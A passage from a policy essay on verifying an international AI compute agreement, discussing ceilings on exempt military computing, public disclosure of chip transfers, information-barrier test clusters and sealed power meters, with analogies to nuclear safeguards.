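Ansari concludes that the hardware methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature. This matters less for inspecting companies than for inspecting governments. A company has to obey national law, can lose its licence or its chip supply, and usually can't get a spy agency to help it defeat a meter. Existing methods may therefore be good enough to check commercial safety practices, provided that the company's own government wants the inspections to work. If the government is secretly helping the company cheat, the inspectors need equipment that can withstand tampering by a state.

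### Limiting what leaves the commercial side

Governments could keep the exemption but limit how much computing it covers. Each would declare the total capacity of its exempt sites without opening them or revealing their locations. The agency would add this figure to the capacity of the listed sites and compare the sum with factory and import records. A large gap would be evidence of a violation, as missing plutonium is in a country that must declare all of it.

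The agreement could also set a ceiling on exempt capacity. One chip in the earlier example performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year, so the number needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) = about 40,000 chips

A ceiling of 20,000 chips would lengthen the run to two years. The agreement would have to measure capacity in operations per second rather than chips, because newer chips are faster. A government at its ceiling could take chips off the list only if it put equal capacity back on, which resembles the replacement rule India accepted for its safeguarded uranium.

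Accepting a ceiling on military computing would be a real concession. Armed forces use large computers for many purposes besides training AI, and some would refuse any ceiling. A ceiling would also reveal roughly how much computing the military has, which governments may guard as closely as Britain once guarded its civil plutonium figures.

Limits on moving models are much harder to enforce. Baker and colleagues mention that a developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them, but this relies on chip security, which they consider unlikely to be robust today. Until chip security improves, a rule against giving a commercial model to an exempt laboratory would depend on company records and on employees willing to report a breach.

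### Publishing what has left

A more modest design would copy Britain's practice of publishing its yearly withdrawals from nuclear safeguards. A government might announce that it had moved 12,000 chips from listed to exempt sites in the past year and obtained three commercial models for classified use. Inspectors at the listed sites could confirm the number of chips. They could also compare the number of models with the company's records, but they would have no physical evidence of whether the government had obtained a fourth.

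Publication would let other governments learn sooner about a shift towards military work, and a sudden rise from 12,000 chips to 200,000 might be the first public sign of a national project. A government that transferred chips secretly would also be making a false statement, which an employee could expose. But publication would not restrain a government willing to announce large transfers.

### Inspecting state sites without revealing their work

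Inspectors could enter state sites if they learned only the answer to a question that both sides had agreed on. American and Russian scientists designed information barriers for plutonium on this principle. Inspectors used a simpler version under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, when they had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, they measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

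For AI, Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the result, while the inspected side protects its secrets by controlling what information leaves the room. A laboratory could bring its model and training records to the cluster, which would output only whether the model had passed an agreed test or its training had stayed below the limit.

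The cluster can test only what the laboratory brings to it, so a government could submit a harmless model and keep the dangerous one elsewhere. This design therefore needs chip accounting as well. The two sides would also have to trust the machine, a problem that the plutonium project never solved. According to Fujimoto and Benz, AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, because experts don't yet agree on any way to examine a model and prove that it won't cause harm.

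Measuring how much computing a site can do is much easier than judging a model. An exempt site could have a sealed electricity meter that showed inspectors only whether its average power had stayed below 20 megawatts. That would allow roughly 20,000 H100s, at about 1 kilowatt each including cooling. The parties would have to lower the threshold as chips became more efficient, and make sure the site had no second power supply. The meter would not show what the computers were doing, but if every exempt site had one and the total stayed below the ceiling, those sites could not complete the 145-day run in the example.
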